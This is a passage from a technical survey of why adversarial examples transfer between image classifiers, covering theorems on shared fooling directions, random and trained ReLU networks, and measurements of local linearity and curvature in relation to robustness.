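If models trained on the same task must have aligned weights, the reason is presumably in the data. Tramèr and colleagues looked for that reason in the class means. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, let $\delta$ be half the difference between the mean images of the positive and negative classes. Their perturbation moves every image along $\delta$ towards the other class, and an attacker can compute this perturbation without a source model.

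A short calculation shows why this works on linear classifiers. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and let the classes be of equal size. The quantity $y f(x)$ is positive when the classifier is right, and its average is $w \cdot \delta$, half the difference between the mean scores of the positive and negative classes. Moving every image by $\delta$ towards the other class lowers every $y f(x)$ by $w \cdot \delta$, so the average falls to zero. Any longer step makes the average negative, so the classifier must misclassify some images. A linear classifier that makes no errors has a positive average, so the same perturbation works against all such classifiers.

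This holds even for the pair of classifiers whose boundaries lean 81° in opposite directions, at least if they classify the data without error. A perturbation computed on one classifier raises the other's score, but moving along the class means lowers both scores. This shared perturbation is more than six times as long as the shortest one for either classifier. A shared fooling direction can therefore exist without transfer in the usual sense, because an attack computed on the source need not follow that direction. The same limitation applies to the other theorems about shared directions.

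To extend the argument to other models, Tramèr and colleagues treated each model as a linear classifier applied to features $\phi(x)$. These features are the outputs of every layer before the last in a network, or the products of pairs of pixels in a quadratic model. The argument about means applies in feature space if two conditions hold. First, the weights must be at least partly aligned with the difference between the two classes' mean features, with a cosine $\Delta$ well above the model's error rate. Second, the features must be pseudo-linear, which means that moving an image towards the other class's mean image must move its features far enough towards that class's mean features, with little movement in other directions.

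In symbols, let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the class means of the features, and let $r$ now stand for the perturbation along $\delta$. The change in the features splits into two perpendicular parts:

$$\phi(x+r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp}$$

The condition is that the average of $-y\alpha$ is at least 1 plus $\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}$ times the average of $|\beta|$. The 1 accounts for the average score, as in the linear case, and the other term allows for sideways movement that helps the correct class. The result guarantees only that the perturbation fools the model with a probability above zero.

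Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the 3s and 7s in MNIST with a perturbation of 2-norm 4, a typical change of 0.14 per pixel. Some of the perturbed images contain a faint trace of the other digit, but a person can still read them easily.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on perturbed digits | Cosine $\Delta$ | Pseudo-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
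| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The convolutional network has the highest cosine of the four, so the condition fails because of its earlier layers rather than its last. The earlier layers do not preserve the direction well enough to turn a shift towards the mean image of a 7 into a large enough shift towards the mean features of a 7. The network still misclassified 24% of the perturbed digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to their bound being loose, because it has to allow for the worst possible sideways movement.

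The proof contains an error that makes the condition too easy to meet. It uses $1-\Delta$ as the largest cosine between the weights and the sideways direction, but for unit vectors the correct limit is $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$. The correction raises the factor on sideways movement from 0.96 to 1.69 for the quadratic model and from 0.47 to 1.08 for the fully connected network. The linear model has no sideways movement, so its "yes" does not change, but the other two would need rechecking. The measured accuracies do not depend on the theorem.

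The perturbation also reduced accuracy on other tasks. On MNIST with all ten digits, a version with a max norm of 0.3 lowered accuracy to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. On DREBIN, a collection of Android applications for malware detection, changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 binary features lowered accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a network.

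These results support a limited form of the shared linear classifier claim. All four models are partly vulnerable along the weight vector of Tanay and Griffin's nearest-centroid classifier. The convolutional network, which is most similar to the models used in most later work on transfer, is the least vulnerable.

### Accurate models with different weaknesses

Adversarial examples may not transfer between two models even when both models are accurate and vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering the 3s and 7s. On the original digits, a linear and a quadratic model were both more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of the adversarial examples with a 2-norm of 4 transferred between them. They then allowed pixels to take negative values and changed two pixels near the centre of each image, giving them opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

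A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel alone gives any information about the class. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly. After training on the altered images, both models were still easy to fool. The usual gradient attack fooled the linear model, while an attack on the quadratic model only had to change the centre pixels. Neither perturbation transferred, and fooling both models required combining the two.

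The earlier guarantee no longer applies because of the class means. If each centre pixel is positive as often as negative in both classes, its mean is the same for 3s and 7s. Moving an image along the difference between the means then does not change the centre pixels, so the feature the quadratic model relies on stays the same.

The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way. But it disproves the claim that adversarial examples must transfer between any two accurate but vulnerable models. The claim about a shared linear classifier holds only if the task also leads both models to use much the same features.

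### Directions shared by every classifier that fits the data

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that all linear classifiers that fit the same training set share a fooling direction. It is the weight vector $w^*$ of the linear SVM for that set. Standard theory gives this vector as a sum over the training images, $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where no $\alpha_i$ is negative and the $\alpha_i$ have the same total in both classes. For any classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$ that labels every training image correctly,

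$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) > 0$$

Including $b$ does not change the sum because the $\alpha_i y_i$ add up to zero, and no term is negative because the classifier labels every example correctly. Moving an image along $w^*$ towards the other class therefore lowers the score that every such classifier gives the correct class.

The proof works for any $\alpha_i$ with these two properties. The difference between the class means and the line from any single 3 to any single 7 both qualify, so the bare theorem requires little. Charles and colleagues call a direction adversarial if some step along it, however long, changes the answer, and a long enough step towards a 7 may produce an image that really looks like a 7.

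A step along $w^*$ slightly longer than the gap between the SVM's boundary and the nearest training image will make each classifier misclassify at least one training image. For other images the step may have to be much longer, and no single length works for all classifiers.

A second theorem covers two linear classifiers trained on separate samples of $n$ images from the same source. It assumes that each is confidently right on all but a share $\rho$ of its own training set, that no weight vector is longer than $B$ and no image longer than $R$, and that the two training procedures are independent. With high probability, one direction then fools both classifiers on at least

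$$(1-2\rho)n - 2BR\sqrt{n} - 4\sqrt{n \ln n}$$

images from each sample. With 10,000 images, $\rho = 5\%$ and $BR = 10$, this comes to about 5,800. With $BR = 40$ the expression is negative and guarantees nothing. The direction is the $w^*$ of the images that both classifiers get right, so an attacker with access to only one of them could not compute it exactly.

For ReLU networks, Charles and colleagues needed much stronger assumptions. Their networks have two layers, with no negative weights in the second, and classify an input as positive when the output exceeds a threshold. The negative region of such a network is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The line from a negative training example to a positive one leaves the negative region of every network that classifies both correctly. Because the region is convex, a parallel line from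 any other negative point also leaves it. Moving far enough in this one direction therefore fools every such network on every input that it classifies as negative. The theorem does not cover positive inputs, and ordinary networks, which have second-layer weights of both signs, need not have a convex region for either class.

The same direction also fools any linear classifier that separates the data, because the set of inputs on either side of a flat boundary is convex. The converse can fail, as Charles and colleagues showed with positive examples at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ and a negative one at $(0,-1)$. The vector $w^*$ points straight up. A ReLU network can classify all three points correctly by labelling as negative only the vertical strip where the first coordinate is between $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The weights printed in their appendix misclassify two of the points, but the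 function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})$ is positive only outside the strip, so it classifies all three correctly. The negative point stays in the strip however far it moves along $w^*$, so that direction never fools the network. The direction from the negative point to $(1,1)$ fools both models just past the halfway mark.

This asymmetry applies to the direction in the theorem, not to an attack computed on the network. The shortest way out of the strip is a sideways step, which has no effect on the linear classifier, so an attacker who looked for the smallest perturbation against this network would find one that does not transfer either.

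Their experiment on MNIST did find an asymmetry with ordinary attacks. They trained 50 networks and 50 linear SVMs, each on 10,000 random images, and computed perturbations with the iterative attack. Perturbations from one model often fooled other models of the same type. The networks' perturbations harmed the SVMs much more than random noise did, but the SVMs' perturbations harmed the networks only slightly more than noise did.

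Charles and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer more easily to models with simpler boundaries. A simpler possible explanation follows from the calculation with correlated weights. The factor $r$ is the same in both directions, but if SVMs need a smaller perturbation, a fraction $r$ of a direct attack is more likely to be enough. Under either explanation, the result is hard to reconcile with the shared linear classifier claim, because if the networks closely resembled the linear classifier for their task, that classifier's perturbations should fool them.

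### ReLU networks with random weights

Other theorems concern untrained networks. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) considered networks of fixed depth with normally distributed random weights, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost any input $x$ with $d$ values, following the gradient over a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output. For an MNIST image, this distance is about 1/28 of the image's norm. The proof establishes that these networks are vulnerable by showing that the gradient stays large near $x$. It does not establish that they are linear there, because a gradient can stay large while changing direction.

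Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved near-linearity for random two-layer networks in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021). With inputs scaled to length $\sqrt{d}$, the output and the length of the gradient are both about 1, so a step of length about 1 is enough to reverse the network's answer. For smooth activations, the gradient changes over that step by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to constants and logarithms, or roughly 2% for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. They proved a similar result for ReLU networks with more hidden units than inputs, but not exponentially many, and described their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to other activation functions.

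In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but they showed that in a wide network these jumps are small compared with the gradient. The proof assumes that the narrowest layer is wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest. For a single hidden layer the exponent is 240, so the required widths are enormous and the theorem describes a limit rather than any real network. If depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random network computes an almost constant function and the adversarial examples disappear.

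The most recent of these theorems comes from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026), which proved that one gradient step of near-optimal length reverses the output of a random convolutional network with probability at least 95%. The proof assumes a fixed depth, layers that do not widen too much, and a smooth activation. The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU, but Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for it too.

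A simplified version of their argument, which follows the gradient continuously, shows how near-linearity leads to adversarial examples. With high probability, the output at $x$ is at most $a$ in size, the gradient at $x$ has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. The gradient's length is therefore at least $2C/3$ along the path, so the output changes by at least $4a/3$ over that distance, which is enough to reverse its sign.

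The results of Bubeck and colleagues and later work are the strongest mathematical support for the local linearity claim, but they cover only networks with random weights. Like the theorem of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, they do not support the shared linear classifier claim, because networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients. Bubeck and colleagues did find a single direction that fools a random ReLU network on most inputs, but it is a sum of that network's own weights, so there is no reason to expect it to fool another random network.

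Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks remain nearly linear after training. Daniely and Schacham tested trained networks, with two to eight layers, on telling odd MNIST digits from even ones. For images scaled to a length of 28, they usually found an adversarial example only a few units away. This agrees with the theory's prediction about distance but does not test whether the trained networks are nearly linear.

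### Networks trained by gradient flow

The theorems relevant to transfer are those in which training creates the shared direction. They mostly study gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that gradient flow can lead two-layer ReLU networks to vulnerable solutions even when robust ones exist, and that a single perturbation then works on the whole training set. The theorem requires the training examples to be nearly perpendicular to each other, so there must be fewer examples than input dimensions, and it doesn't apply to new examples.

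Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both restrictions in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, with centres at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin and nearly perpendicular to each other. Every example has its cluster's label, $+1$ or $-1$. If the training loss becomes small enough, gradient flow moves towards a network that satisfies the optimality conditions for finding the smallest weights that classify every training example by a fixed margin. They proved that every network satisfying these conditions classifies new examples well, and that with high probability a single perturbation fools all of these networks on nearly all inputs. This holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights.

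The perturbation points along $\sum_j y^{(j)}\mu^{(j)}$, where $\mu^{(j)}$ is the centre of cluster $j$ and $y^{(j)}$ is its label. The attacker adds or subtracts the perturbation depending on the input's class. The sum is also the weight vector of a simple linear classifier that solves the task. If the two classes have the same number of clusters, the sum points along the difference between the class means, the direction that Tramèr and colleagues used on the digits.

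This direction is so effective because it changes the input slightly along all the cluster directions at once, and the effects add up. Suppose that $d$ is 10,000 and there are 100 exactly perpendicular clusters with almost no spread. Each centre is 100 from the origin and 141 from every other centre, but only 10 from the linear classifier's boundary. With $k$ clusters, the distance to the boundary is $\sqrt{d/k}$, so quadrupling the number of clusters halves it. The theorem gives the same rate for trained networks, up to a constant, as long as each class has a fixed share of the clusters.

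Frei and colleagues constructed a robust network for these data, with one hidden unit per cluster and thresholds that leave only one unit active near any typical input. The network responds only to changes along one cluster direction, and reversing its classification requires a perturbation longer than $\sqrt{d}/8$, however many clusters there are. When there are many clusters, gradient flow never converges to this solution. The networks it converges to are nonlinear but remain sensitive to all $k$ directions, as the linear classifier is.

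This is close to the shared linear classifier claim, since the trained networks share a weakness with one linear classifier that depends only on the data. However, the theorem doesn't show that the networks are nearly linear, or that a gradient attack on one of them would find the common direction. An attacker who knows the cluster centres could compute the perturbation without any source model. The task is also easy, because a linear classifier separates these clusters almost perfectly.

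Some theorems go further and show that the networks become linear classifiers. Frei and colleagues cite three earlier papers on networks of leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of negative values instead of setting them to zero. Gradient flow on a two-layer network of this kind converges to a linear classifier if the data are linearly separable and some further assumptions hold, so the 2014 claim is close to literally true in that setting.

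The outcome may depend on the activation function as well as the data. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) studies similar clustered data and conjectures that, with suitable starting weights, replacing ReLU with a modified version called pReLU leads gradient flow to a robust classifier instead. If that is right, two networks could train on the same clusters and both classify new examples well without any small perturbation fooling them both.

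## Measurements of linearity along the perturbation

The theorems on random networks don't establish whether trained networks are nearly linear, so the local linearity claim has to be tested by measurement. The evidence needed depends on the version of the claim. In the strong version, the original and perturbed inputs lie in the same linear region, so the gradient of every score is identical at both inputs. In the weak version, the perturbation may cross many regions, but the gradient changes so little that its value at the original input still predicts the change in the scores.

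### The change along the path

Let $s(x)$ be the correct class's lead, meaning its score minus the score of some wrong class. The model misclassifies the input once the lead is negative. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the lead by the integral of the slope along the straight path from $x$ to $x+\eta$:

$$s(x+\eta) - s(x) = \int_0^1 \eta \cdot \nabla s(x + t\eta)\,dt$$

In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each linear region, so the integral becomes a sum over the regions that the path crosses, each weighted by its share of the path. In the strong version of linearity the sum has only one term, while in the weak version all the terms have about the same slope. An attacker can fool the model without either condition, as long as the total is negative enough to cancel the lead.

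Suppose the correct class leads by 3 and the perturbation follows a path of length 1 through four regions of equal length. The slope along the path is −8 in the first region, so a linear prediction from the original input gives a final lead of −5. The slopes in the other three regions are −2, +1 and −7, which makes the average slope −4. The lead therefore ends at −1, and the attack succeeds. The strong version is false here because the path has three bends, and the weak version holds poorly because the linear prediction overstates the change by a factor of two.

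The same formula covers transfer if $\eta$ comes from the source model and $s$ is the lead in the target. For the attack to transfer, the perturbation must align with the target's average gradient along the path. Linearity in the target helps only by making the gradient at the original input a good estimate of that average. Whether a more linear source model produces perturbations that transfer better is a separate question.

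Measurements of the weak version also depend on whether they use the scores or the loss, because cross-entropy is curved even when the scores are exactly linear. For example, if a perturbation lowers the probability that a two-class linear classifier gives the correct class from 99% to 1%, the gradient of the score stays the same, but the loss gradient grows to 99 times its original length. The loss rises by 4.6, whereas extrapolating linearly from its initial slope gives a rise of 0.09. A measurement on the loss therefore combines the nonlinearity of the network with that of the loss function.

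### The plot from 2014

The original evidence for linearity along the perturbation came from a single MNIST image, a 4. Goodfellow and colleagues moved the image back and forth along the direction of the one-step attack and plotted a maxout network's scores for the ten classes. They described the scores as "conspicuously piecewise linear", and the wrong answers were stable over a wide range of epsilon.

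The stability of the wrong answers is good evidence, at least for this image, that adversarial examples don't lie in small pockets. The straight lines are weaker evidence for local linearity than they appear to be. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so its scores along any line form a finite number of straight segments, and the two outermost segments continue forever. Long straight stretches are therefore unsurprising at the large values of epsilon on the plot, where the image no longer resembles a digit. The local linearity claim concerns the much shorter stretch within an epsilon of about 0.25, where bends would be hard to see on a plot that wide.

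### Counting the linear pieces

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents EXACTLINE, an algorithm that finds every point where a piecewise linear network bends along the line between two inputs. It divides the line at these points into pieces on which the network is exactly linear.

It works through the network layer by layer. Along a line from $Q$ to $R$, the value entering ReLU unit $i$ changes at a constant rate from $Q_i$ to $R_i$. It can therefore cross zero at most once, at the fraction

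$$\alpha_i = \frac{-Q_i}{R_i - Q_i}$$

of the way along, if that fraction is between 0 and 1. Sorting the crossings of all the units gives the pieces for that layer. Each piece leaves the layer as a straight segment, and the algorithm then repeats the calculation for that segment in the next layer.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a one-layer network that assesses a loan applicant by age and income. Along the line from age 20 with an income of \$30,000 to age 30 with \$50,000, the input to the first unit rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero a third of the way along. The input to the second unit falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero two thirds of the way along. These two crossings divide the line into three pieces.

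The algorithm took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units but over an hour on large ImageNet networks, because of their very large max-pooling layers. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linearity explanation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They counted the linear pieces per unit of distance along the line from each test image to its one-step adversarial example, and did the same for a random perturbation of equal size.

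The lines to the adversarial examples crossed many pieces, which rules out the strong version for these networks. They also crossed more pieces than the random lines. For normally trained networks, the median ratio of adversarial to random crossings was 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. The difference was less consistent on MNIST, where about a quarter of the ratios were below 1.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the 2014 explanation needs only a reasonably constant gradient, although they concluded that they had falsified its fundamental assumption. Goodfellow and colleagues described their own plot as piecewise linear and did not claim that an image and its adversarial example share a linear region.

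### The size of the bends

The number of linear pieces in a function does not measure how sharply the function bends between them. A chain of a thousand segments whose slopes alternate between 0.99 and 1.01 is almost a straight line. The absolute value function has only two pieces, but no straight line comes close to it on both sides of zero. The wide random networks in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem have many bends but are still nearly linear.

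The higher count along the attack's direction may even result from nearly linear behaviour. A perturbation that lines up with the weights changes the values entering a layer faster than a random one does, so more of those values cross zero over the same distance. Sotoudeh and Thakur take the higher count to mean that adversarial directions are unusually nonlinear. The counts alone do not show which reading is correct.

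Another of their experiments suggests that most individual bends have little effect on the integral of the gradient along a line. On three CIFAR-10 networks, they integrated the gradient along the line from a black image to each test image, a calculation researchers use to estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. These lines had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. Sampling the gradient at about 90, 90 and 220 evenly spaced points, respectively, came within 5% of the exact integral, excluding cases that needed more than 1,000 points. This result doesn't support the weak version, which requires a single gradient, taken at the original image, to be enough.

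Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the weak version directly by comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece on the way to the adversarial example, weighting each piece by its length. The difference averaged more than 250% over all the images. If they measured the length of the difference relative to the length of the original gradient, the later gradients must have been at least one and a half times as long as the original on average, because even completely reversing a gradient without changing its length would give a difference of only 200%.

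This is the strongest measured evidence against the weak version, but we can't determine from it how far off the predicted change in the scores was, because only the part of the gradient along the perturbation affects that change. A difference of 250% could arise if the gradient grew to 3.5 times its original length without turning, and the attack would then change the scores 3.5 times as much as predicted. It could also arise if the gradient gained a component perpendicular to the perturbation and 2.5 times as long as the original gradient, and the prediction would then be exactly right.

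Some of the change may also come from the loss function. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the starting gradient as the one that the one-step attack uses, normally the loss gradient. That gradient is close to zero when a model is very confident, and it grew 99-fold in the two-class example even though the classifier was perfectly linear. A few images with near-zero starting gradients could dominate an average of relative differences. A better test would divide the actual change in the lead by the predicted change for each image.

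That ratio would also work for networks with no linear pieces to count. A vision transformer multiplies together values computed from the input, so its scores are curved almost everywhere. This design makes the strong version false for vision transformers, so only the weak version is left to test.

### Random noise and flat boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, examined a different kind of linearity, the flatness of the boundary between classes. If the boundary is flat, then, as with a linear loss, the 2-norm of the perturbation needed in a given direction is inversely proportional to the cosine of the angle between that direction and the shortest path to the boundary. In an input space with $d$ dimensions, this cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a random direction, so random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest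 perturbation. For the ImageNet networks they tested, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 400.

They also considered an attacker who is limited to a random subspace with $m$ dimensions but can choose the best direction within it. The cosine between that direction and the shortest perturbation is about $\sqrt{m/d}$, so the attacker's perturbation must be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, it must be about 10 times as long.

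Fawzi and colleagues proved that these relations hold approximately for curved boundaries too, if the curvature is small enough. At each point on the boundary, they consider the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, from either side. They define the curvature as the inverse of the radius of the smallest of these balls. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, their condition requires this radius to be at least about 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

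To test the prediction, they divided the perturbation's measured length by its predicted length and averaged this ratio over 1,000 images for each network. They used LeNet, an early convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger convolutional networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. For subspaces with 1% to 100% of the dimensions, every average was between 1.00 and 1.10. The test could easily have failed, because the ratio at 1% would have been 0.1 if the boundary had been the same distance from each image in every direction.

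The agreement also held for a subspace that was not random. Fawzi and colleagues restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes. This subspace had one dimension for every 228 of the image, so the predicted length of the perturbation was about 15 times the minimum. The resulting message was invisible in the image, but it made the network classify the image as "pineapple". Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, later derived similar relations for two common kinds of random noise and found that they accurately predicted the robustness of deep image classifiers.

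These results support the broad directions claim over a considerable distance. The best perturbation in a subspace with 1% of the dimensions has a cosine of about 0.1 with the shortest perturbation that fools the network, and it needs about ten times the length to fool it. In the earlier calculation, a perturbation transferred between linear classifiers with a correlation of 0.1 also needed ten times the epsilon of a direct attack. Extra length therefore makes up for poor alignment in these networks much as it does in a linear classifier. But a perturbation computed on another model is not a random direction, and the boundary could be more curved along the directions that models share.

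A flat boundary does not imply linear scores either. If the lead is the cube of a linear function, the boundary is flat but the slope changes all along the path. Curvature is difficult to measure in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues inspected two-dimensional slices instead. The boundaries in these slices looked nearly flat except where they met.

### More linear networks that are harder to fool

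Most of the measurements found that robust networks are more linear than normally trained ones, although one might expect the opposite if linearity makes networks vulnerable. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces along the attack's direction in networks that they had trained with DiffAI, a method that aims for provable robustness. Normally trained networks had a median of 3.1 times as many pieces on MNIST and 3.4 times as many on CIFAR-10. The paper's headline figure of up to five times matches the upper quartile on CIFAR-10.

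The result was less clear for adversarial training with an iterative attack. On CIFAR-10, the normally trained networks had a median of 1.5 times as many pieces as the adversarially trained ones. On MNIST the ratio was 0.88, so the adversarially trained networks had slightly more pieces. A network can therefore be robust without having a low count. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or something else causes both.

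In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured how sharply the loss bends rather than how many times. They found that adversarial training greatly reduces this curvature. They then trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and reported that these were about as robust as adversarially trained networks.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest error that the linear prediction makes anywhere within epsilon of an image:

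$$\gamma(\epsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big|J(x+\delta) - J(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x J(x)\big|$$

They adversarially trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255, varying the number of attack steps. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1, and the network classified about 46% of test images correctly under a strong attack. With one or two steps, which left the loss sharply curved, $\gamma$ was around 10 and the accuracy under attack was 0%.

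Qin and colleagues then trained networks to keep $\gamma$ small. With two steps of search per update and no other penalty, a network reached 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, whereas adversarial training with two steps reached 0%. Their full method adds a penalty on the initial slope. On ImageNet, at an epsilon of 4/255, it reached 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. They retested the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The network they trained with it reached 45.4%, above the 37.6% of the published network but below the 48.8% of adversarial training.

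A simple bound in the same work helps reconcile these results with the 2014 explanation. For any perturbation $\delta$ within epsilon,

$$|J(x+\delta) - J(x)| \le |\delta \cdot \nabla_x J(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon,x)$$

The second term is small when the loss is nearly linear. The first term is how much the loss would increase if it were exactly linear, and for the one-step attack it equals epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. The steeper a linear function is, the easier it is therefore to fool. The 2014 argument that many small changes add up concerns the first term.

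Penalising $\gamma$ alone works because it reduces the first term as well. Cross-entropy is curved, so the loss cannot be both steep and nearly linear over the whole range of the attack. Qin and colleagues showed that

$$|\delta \cdot \nabla_x J(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p}\,(\gamma + e)}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class at $x$ and $e$ is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If $p$ is 0.9, $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $e$ is negligible, the first term is at most 0.47, and the loss can rise by at most 0.57. The probability of the correct class then stays above 50%, so the model still answers correctly. The steep two-class classifier from the earlier example has perfectly linear scores, but its $\gamma$ is at least 4.5.

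In this work, a locally linear loss is nearly flat around the image. The training experiments cannot isolate the effect of linearity, because the penalty that reduces the nonlinearity also reduces the slope.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that a linear classifier cannot be constant near every training image and still give different images different answers, while a network with a hidden layer can. A network that does this is flat within epsilon of each image and changes its answer between images. It is more linear than an ordinary network at the scale of a perturbation but less linear at the scale of the distance between classes. The claim that ordinary networks are too linear can therefore be true at the larger scale even though robust networks are more linear at the smaller one. The results fit less well with the 2014 suggestion that more nonlinear units would make networks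 resistant, since smoother networks turned out to be more robust.

Later work used low curvature in training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that low-curvature activation functions largely prevent robust overfitting, in which a network's resistance to attacks on new images declines as adversarial training continues. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalised the same gap between the loss and its linear prediction to keep low-compute adversarial training from failing. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculated an upper limit on a network's curvature from limits on its layers, and proposed using that limit as a penalty during training.

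A limit on curvature is useful because it can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size will fool the network. If the correct class leads by $s$, the gradient of the lead has length $g$, and that gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then a step of length $r$ leaves a lead of at least

$$s - gr - \tfrac{1}{2}Lr^2$$

With $s = 1$, $g = 1$ and $L = 4$, no step shorter than 0.5 can change the network's answer. Removing the curvature doubles that distance to 1. But if the slope is 10, the distance is only 0.1 even for a linear network.

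## Tests of whether networks resemble one linear classifier

Two networks can each be nearly linear and still have unrelated gradients, as networks with independent random weights do. Testing the claim that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier therefore requires comparing models. If it is true, their gradients at a given image should point in similar directions. A perturbation that fools several of them should also push them towards the same wrong class, and the linear classifier should make that mistake too.

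### The 2014 agreement test

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the claim on MNIST. They computed adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear, and a shallow RBF network, whose units respond only near a stored point. They counted how often each shallow model gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network.

| | All examples that fooled the maxout network | Only examples that both models got wrong |
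|---|---|---|
| Softmax gives the maxout network's class | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF gives the maxout network's class | 16.0% | 54.3% |

They also found that the RBF network gave the softmax classifier's class 53.6% of the time, presumably counting only examples that both got wrong.

The first column combines how often the shallow model makes a mistake with how often its mistakes match the maxout network's. A model that classifies the perturbed digit correctly cannot give the maxout network's wrong answer, so a model that is harder to fool gets a lower score even if all its mistakes match. Dividing the first column by the second gives the shallow model's error rate, which was about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the RBF network on the examples that fooled the maxout network. The softmax classifier's score in the first column is 3.4 times the RBF network's because it made 2.2 times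 as many mistakes and its mistakes matched 1.6 times as often. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that differing error rates largely explain the first column.

The second column has a weakness too, because its two figures cover different digits. The 29% that fooled the RBF network may be digits that the attack moved unusually close to another class, where many classifiers would make the same mistake. Comparing the models on digits that fooled all three would avoid this.

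Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from the 53.6% that the RBF network itself has a strong linear component. There may be a simple reason for that. Suppose the network has one unit per class, each with a stored point $\mu_k$, and that all the units have the same width. The network then chooses the class whose stored point is nearest to the input, and the squared distance is

$$\|x-\mu_k\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\mu_k \cdot x + \|\mu_k\|^2$$

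The first term is the same for every class, so only linear functions of $x$ affect the comparison between classes. The network's confidence falls nonlinearly with distance, but it chooses the same class as a linear classifier would. If the widths differ, the boundaries are curved. The 2014 network was therefore less useful as an example of a nonlinear model the closer its widths were to equal.

### Digits that are easy to confuse

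Unrelated models would agree one time in nine only if every wrong digit were equally likely, but a distorted 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0. If two models make unrelated mistakes on a given digit but have the same probability $q_i$ of choosing each wrong class $i$, they agree with probability $\sum_i q_i^2$. When one wrong class has probability $q$ and the other eight share the rest equally, this becomes

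$$q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{8}$$

This reaches 54% when $q$ is 73%, and 84.6% when $q$ is 92%. The RBF network's agreement with the maxout network could therefore arise just because most digits are usually mistaken for one particular other digit. The softmax classifier's agreement would require that one mistake to be extremely dominant.

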